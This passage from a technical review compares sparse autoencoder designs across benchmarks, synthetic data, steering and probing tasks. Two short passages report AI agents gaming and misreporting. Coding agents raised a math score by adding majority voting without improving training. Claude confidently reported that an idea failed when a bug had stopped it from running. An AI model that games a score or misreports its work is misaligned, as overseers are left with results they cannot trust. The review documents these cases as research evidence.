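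No later work seems to have tested either set of changes on language models. The closest result comes from *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Sakana AI system in which coding agents propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. One of its tasks was to improve a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B-it (the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B). The score rewarded better reconstruction at a fixed sparsity, as long as the language model behaved normally and the latents stayed in use. The researchers ran 20 rounds of ideas with each of 14 combinations of language model and agent software.

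So agents can run the loop directly on language models, but the problem with richer encoders appeared there too. One lowered reconstruction error but worsened a metric based on perturbing features. If that metric was TPP or something similar, the decline is weak evidence by itself. Still, the decline fits the synthetic results, in which extra encoding steps improved reconstruction but made the features worse. Lange and colleagues cite this result as an example of a trade-off that a single search score can hide.

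### The dispute over climbing noise

In the comments on Chanin's post, a co-author of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) objected to letting agents optimise directly against the evaluation. Agents can try far more ideas than people can, so many of the gains they report may be noise. The commenter's extreme example was Andrej Karpathy's automated research run, in which the last improvement was a change of random seed.

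The commenter's paper shows how to check for this. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and ranked them by error on validation data. The researchers then measured the final designs on separate test data, some of which they deliberately made different in kind from the validation data. For example, one validation set contained only harmless requests unrelated to coding, while the matching test set contained only coding requests.

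The error on the test data fell from 3.53% for the starting type of probe to 2.53% for the final design, a smaller gain than the validation scores had suggested. The researchers attribute a large early drop in validation error to "climbing randomness", meaning that some seeds happened to suit the weighted score. They reduced this noise by training each design from several seeds.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also measured how much choosing the best of 100 seeds improves a probe. For each type of probe, the researchers chose the seed with the lowest validation loss. Most of the validation gain did not carry over to the test set, where the loss was a median of only 0.003 lower than with a typical seed. Changing from the simplest type of probe to the best lowered the test loss by 0.039, about 13 times as much.

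Chanin largely agreed with the objection, replying that a lot of automated research will amount to optimizing for noise and that his own experiment probably contains plenty of this. He still thinks the approach is worthwhile if 10% of the results are real insights and the rest are noise, or if an agent's idea leads a person to a better one.

That argument depends on being able to find the 10%. At more than $1,000 per test, testing ten candidates to find one real improvement would cost over $10,000, and SAEBench might still miss it. The argument is stronger for ideas that a person can judge without a score. Chanin had never heard of LISTA, but he could see why a second encoding step might help. The commenter noted that researchers had already used similar classical algorithms with SAEs in 2024.

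SAEBench has no separate test set of this kind. A researcher could make one by letting the agent tune on half of the sae-probes datasets and keeping the other half for a single final comparison. This would check whether the gain extends to new concepts, though both halves would measure only probing performance.

### Mistakes in running and reading experiments

A separate test set can't catch every error. In one of Claude's rounds, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It corrected this only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running. Claude also tended to keep building on the first changes that worked, and needed prompting to try something very different.

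Agents can also raise a score by changing how it is calculated. In another task for *The Agentic Scientist*, agents were supposed to improve the training of a language model for mathematics. In two of three runs with one type of agent, they also made the model answer each question several times and take a majority vote, which raised accuracy without improving the training. The system's automatic checks didn't flag this, and Lange and colleagues found it only by inspecting the programs.

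*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the related skill of using an existing SAE rather than designing one. Ten AI agents searched Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,072 latents for the best latent for each of 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese. They could write their own test sentences and see which latents fired. The score combines how strongly the chosen latent fires compared with others, how well it separates the concept from similar text, and how well it steers the language model's output toward the concept.

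The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for latents chosen by experts. The best agent came close to the experts on separating concepts (92.9 against 98.9) but not on steering (31.5 against 57.8). Agents often designed sensible tests and then misread the results. For example, Claude Opus 5 compared matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a latent that fired more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

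In a tuning loop, a misreading like this can lead an agent to drop a good idea. The final comparison covers only the ideas the agent kept, so someone also has to check the code and raw results of the rejected ones.

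## Whether the rankings hold on tasks the variants were not tuned for

Researchers chose most current SAE designs using a few scores on a few language models. Someone who uses one of these designs may care about a different metric, language model, dataset or task. A ranking can hold under one of these changes but not another, so each needs its own evidence.

### A different metric

If two metrics both measure quality, they should rank the same SAEs similarly. In Chanin's audit, the rank correlation between two metrics averaged +0.44 for the four SAEs that differ in design and k, but only +0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants.

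Even a correlation of +0.44 is modest. Four SAEs make six pairs, and two metrics with a correlation of 0.4 rank two of those pairs in opposite orders. On the Matryoshka variants, sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, so they rank four of the six pairs in opposite orders, and the best variant on one isn't the best on the other. This is only weak evidence of a real conflict, since two random orderings of four SAEs would differ on at least four pairs three times in eight.

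The +0.44 average may also overstate how similarly the metrics rank designs. Loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP all tend to rise with L0, so they could all rank k = 100 above k = 50 but differ on how they rank Matryoshka and BatchTopK. Many of the 30 measures behind the average are also the same metric at different settings, such as SCR with 2, 5 and 10 latents.

Luck in training can't explain the +0.08, because every measure was applied to the same four SAEs from one training seed. If one run had produced a better SAE by chance, all valid metrics should have ranked it higher. Scoring noise could explain part of it. Chanin's text describes the rankings as averages over checkpoints, but a chart caption describes them as scores at the last checkpoint, which would be noisier.

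Most measures rank these variants differently when the training seed changes. Chanin lists how well each measure's rankings agree between seeds, and the correlations average only about 0.24 over all 34 measures. Only four measures, all from the core reconstruction tests, gave the same order with every seed. A small win on one metric is therefore weak evidence that the variant will win on another metric or in another training run.

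### A different language model

In SAEBench's own results, Matryoshka leads on SCR on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M, although the trends in reconstruction are similar on both models.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly. If its activations barely distinguished men from women, no SAE could represent gender in a few latents, so the scores would not show a better design's advantage.

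Two results on Pythia models fit this explanation poorly. The SAEBench team found that probes on the full activation vector of the larger Pythia-1B were 94% accurate on the sparse-probing tasks, so that model at least represents the concepts clearly. *Aligned Training* also reports higher SCR scores than a standard baseline at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. If that gain is real, SCR can separate SAEs on the small model, and something else must explain why Matryoshka SAEs don't lead there.

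The explanation also suggests that SCR scores should be higher on more capable language models. Chanin's scores for four public SAEs, averaged over five runs each, allow a rough check:

| Language model | Latents | Sparse probing, one latent | sae-probes, one latent | SCR, 20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | about 32,000 | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.181 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 16,000 | 0.756 | 0.763 | 0.363 |
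| Gemma-2-2B | about 65,000 | 0.722 | 0.763 | 0.263 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 32,000 | 0.782 | 0.742 | 0.163 |

Both probing scores are lowest on GPT-2 small, as the explanation predicts. But a larger language model doesn't guarantee a higher SCR score, since the SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, by far the largest of the three models, has the lowest. The four SAEs also differ in width, layer and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of the language model.

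Part of the reversal could also come from comparing the designs at different effective sizes. Activation vectors have 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B and 768 in Pythia-160M, so an SAE with 65,536 latents has about 28 latents per entry on Gemma and 85 on Pythia. This difference could affect the ranking, since Matryoshka's lead changes with width and L0 even within Gemma-2-2B.

A better test would be to train the same designs in the same way on a model larger than Gemma-2-2B. Ghosh and colleagues use a similar setup, with ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs of about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. If weak concepts in Pythia-160M are the cause, Matryoshka should lead on SCR on Qwen3-8B as it does on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma Scope 2 can't provide this test for Gemma 3 because it changes several things at once.

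### Synthetic data

SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark with known features, tests whether a ranking holds on different data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on it at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each value. Matryoshka had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 despite poor reconstruction. Similarly, it leads on most SAEBench metrics but not on loss recovered. Before Claude's tuning run, Matryoshka's best GT-MCC was 0.78 and its best GT-F1 was 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly the same GT-F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25.

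Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, had the best reconstruction of the five designs but scored poorly on GT-MCC and GT-F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give this design's scores only in charts.

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It starts with the whole activation vector as the remainder, $r_0 = x$. At each step it picks the latent whose decoder direction $d_i$ matches the remainder best, then subtracts that latent's contribution:

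$$l_t = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\; d_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{l_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{l_t}$$

The version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested always takes k steps, even when little remains to explain.

An invented example shows how this can improve reconstruction with the wrong latents. Suppose a token contains feature A, with direction (1, 0), at strength 5 and feature B, with direction (0, 1), at strength 2. The activation vector is (5, 2). The SAE has a latent for A and one for an absent feature C, with direction (0.6, 0.8), but none for B. The SAE first selects the latent for A at strength 5, which leaves (0, 2) and a squared error of 4. It then selects the latent for C at strength 1.6, because C points partly toward B. This reduces the squared error to 1.44, but the latent for C has fired on a token that doesn't contain C.

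The more the features overlap, the more often such accidental matches occur. To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the length of the activation vectors, originally 768 entries, between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the L0 of the SAEs at 25. Shorter vectors force the features closer together. By their scaling rule, the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour should range from about 0.26 at the shortest length to 0.11 at the longest. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance even though its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell, while the other designs explained less.

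The synthetic result matches Chanin's earlier (2025) finding that, on language models, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench. Flawed metrics could have explained the low SAEBench scores alone, but the synthetic result makes that less likely because the true features are known in the synthetic setting.

Matryoshka's lead also held up when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations between features, how often features fire and the depth of the hierarchy. The exception came when they raised the standard deviation of the features' strengths from 0.5 to as much as 10, about twice the average strength. At high values, the basic ReLU design had the best GT-MCC of all five, and they don't know why.

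None of these tests removes the hierarchy, which the Matryoshka design was built to handle. The deeper version has 128 trees with two children per parent and six levels below the root. If the total number of features is unchanged, nearly all of them belong to trees, compared with two thirds in the standard version. Synthetic data without a hierarchy can give quite different rankings. When Korznikov and colleagues used independent features, TopK recovered far more of them than BatchTopK, even though the two are close on most SAEBench results, with BatchTopK slightly ahead on reconstruction.

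Chanin and Garriga-Alonso replaced the standard auxiliary loss for dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs with a separate loss for each prefix, which improved these SAEs, mainly at low L0. They also adjusted JumpReLU's settings for the synthetic data. These choices are sensible, but they mean the comparison is partly between designs the researchers had tuned for this benchmark.

### Tasks that compare several designs

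Researchers can test SAEs on real neural networks with partly known answers by training a language model on board-game transcripts and checking whether an SAE's latents track facts about the board, such as which piece is on a square. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Bussmann and colleagues' board-game experiments do not distinguish Matryoshka from the other designs.

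This tie is informative because Matryoshka's own developers reported it. The design may help only when concepts have several levels, from general to specific, and board positions may have fewer of these levels than professions or words do. Alternatively, all the designs may have done too well on board positions for any one to score much higher than the rest.

Steering provides a test with a more practical goal. A researcher strengthens one latent while the language model writes, in the hope of pushing the text toward a concept such as baseball. *AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, has a judge model rate each text from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept ($C$), follows the user's instruction ($I$) and reads as fluent English ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

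$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero, as happens when steering is strong enough to turn the text into nonsense.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEBench's autointerp score predicts this steering score. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering five designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), six L0 values from about 50 to 820, and three language models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of SAEs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

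The overall tau was 0.298, so the two scores agree on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparisons at equal sparsity matter more for choosing between designs, and their average tau was only 0.165, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Agreement was strongest in sparse SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. It fell to 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820.

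These figures are even weaker evidence about designs than they seem. Each group at equal L0 contains 15 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs and three language models. Of the 105 possible pairs, only 30 compare two designs on the same language model. The other 75 compare SAEs for different models, so differences between models could account for much of the agreement. Agreement also varied by model, with a tau of 0.46 on Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.31 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.22 on Gemma-2-2B, the main model in SAEBench.

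The choice of latents also strongly affects steering. To select latents, Wang and colleagues strengthened one at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed. Steering with the latents that caused the largest changes raised the score by 52.5% on average compared with the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, the correlation between autointerp and steering disappeared and sometimes turned negative. A ranking of designs for steering could therefore depend on how the researcher picks latents from each SAE.

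The steering tasks in this study also differed between SAEs. Wang and colleagues drew 100 latents from each SAE's own dictionary and steered toward the concepts those latents seemed to represent. An SAE with many latents for common, easily mentioned topics could therefore score higher than one with latents for obscure or abstract features.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) question an assumption behind most of SAEBench, that a concept is a single direction. The days of the week, for example, form a ring in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tested how SAEs represent such curved shapes, which they call manifolds. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens, at L0 values of 64, 128 and 256.

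Bhalla and colleagues found that the SAEs had spread each shape over many latents, which each covered a small region and partly duplicated one another. They added latents one at a time, choosing the most useful each time, and measured how well they reconstructed each shape. Accuracy kept rising well beyond the number of latents that the shape's dimensions would require, which is small for a ring because a ring lies in a plane.

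This main result is an average over all five designs, so it shows a shared weakness but doesn't rank them. Bhalla and colleagues also analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, which could have excluded more SAEs from designs with weaker reconstruction. They did find that designs divide the space around the days of the week differently. TopK latents, for example, separate the days by angle.

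If many concepts are curved, a design could outscore others on SAEBench for the wrong reason. An SAE with one latent for Wednesday would do well on a single-latent probe for Wednesday. An SAE that represents the whole week with three latents might do worse on it, even though its description of the week is more compact.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Several well-known results address whether to use an SAE at all, rather than how SAE variants rank. *AxBench* compared steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found that prompting worked best, followed by finetuning. Among the best methods for detecting concepts was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

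Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about probing in the original study behind sae-probes. According to Chanin's summary, probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data was scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results that agree with both studies, including on a safety-relevant probing task, and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

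*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test of whether a method can find where a language model represents a variable it uses to solve a task. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best, and SAE latents did no better than individual neurons. In SAEBench's sparse probing, by contrast, every SAE clearly beats single entries of the activation vector. So the advantage of SAEs over raw activations can disappear when the task changes from recognising a concept in text to finding the variables behind a model's answers.

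None of these findings contradicts a ranking of SAE designs. Matryoshka could be the best SAE for probing and still perform worse than logistic regression. But if every design performs much worse than a simple method, the differences between designs matter less in practice.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs because it used poor labels for the latents. *AxBench* used descriptions written by a language model, while Jørgensen and Hansen used the tags, such as "baseball", that users add to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They treated each latent as a classifier that predicts a tag when the latent fires on a large enough share of a post's tokens. After removing rare tags and latents with little influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags.

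They also chose a steering strength for each latent separately, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all. With these changes, SAEs came close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small number of added weights. SAEs still did worse than prompting, the strongest baseline, so the paper's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines holds only for some of them.

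The choice of concepts also favours SAEs. *AxBench* starts with a concept and tests whether each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead start with the latents and keep the concepts that match them best, so concepts without a good latent are never tested. The comparison with prompting is fair because prompting was tested on the same concepts, but the LoRA figure appears to come from the original benchmark, which used its own concepts.

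However, after setting the parameters on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B with seven Stack Exchange forums, they also tested the method on layer 17 and on four other forums. They found that SAEs with low L0 and SAEs with high L0 could both steer well, whereas Wang and colleagues had found the clearest link between interpretability and steering at low L0. All the SAEs were JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, so the study can't rank SAE designs.

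SAEs have also proved useful for images. In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to choose a small training set that covers rare visual concepts. With 10% of a bird dataset, a classifier trained on their selection was 42.9% accurate, compared with 35.6% for a random selection and 39.7% for the best competing method. Another method that selects images by SAE concepts reached 37.5%. How Zhang and colleagues used the latents seems to have mattered a good deal, so better results on such a task need not come from a better SAE.

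### Which rankings have had an outside test

The table compares the main claims about designs with the evidence from other models, data and tasks. A dash means that none of the studies discussed makes the comparison.

| Claim | Other language models | Synthetic data | Tasks outside SAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka leads on SCR and other concept metrics | SCR lead absent on Pythia-160M | best GT-MCC and GT-F1 in most settings | no clear difference on board games |
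| Matching Pursuit reconstructs best but scores poorly elsewhere | – | same pattern, stronger with more overlap | – |
| BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK | similar reconstruction trends on Pythia-160M | TopK recovers more independent features | – |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU are about level | – | nearly equal GT-F1 at L0 of 20 and 25 | – |
| Tree SAEs and MetaSAEs improve on their baselines | one GPT-2 model each | – | – |

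The newest designs have the least outside evidence, but older claims have gaps too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that Gated SAEs reportedly need about half as many active latents as a basic SAE, and that the same is reported for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on a target other than activation reconstruction. No matched comparison shows which is better or whether combining them would yield both gains.

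Many of these tests also share authors. The Matryoshka paper and SAEBench have authors in common, Chanin worked on both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, and Can Rager, who co-led SAEBench, is an author of the manifold study. Four *AxBench* authors had earlier helped create RAVEL, which SAEBench adopted. People who work together may share assumptions about what makes a good SAE, such as the importance of hierarchy. But shared authorship hasn't stopped unfavourable results from being published, as Chanin's audit and the board-game tie show.

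A bigger weakness is that the tests share a model layer and datasets. SAEBench, Chanin's audit, and the studies by Ghosh et al. and Wang et al. all use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so a peculiarity of that layer could produce the same ranking in all four. The datasets also overlap. For example, a design tuned on sae-probes has already been tuned on the data from Kantamneni et al.

The steering study by Wang and colleagues is the most independent comparison of several designs, with different authors, three language models and a task from outside SAEBench. However, it leaves out Matryoshka and uses SAEBench's autointerp score to measure interpretability.
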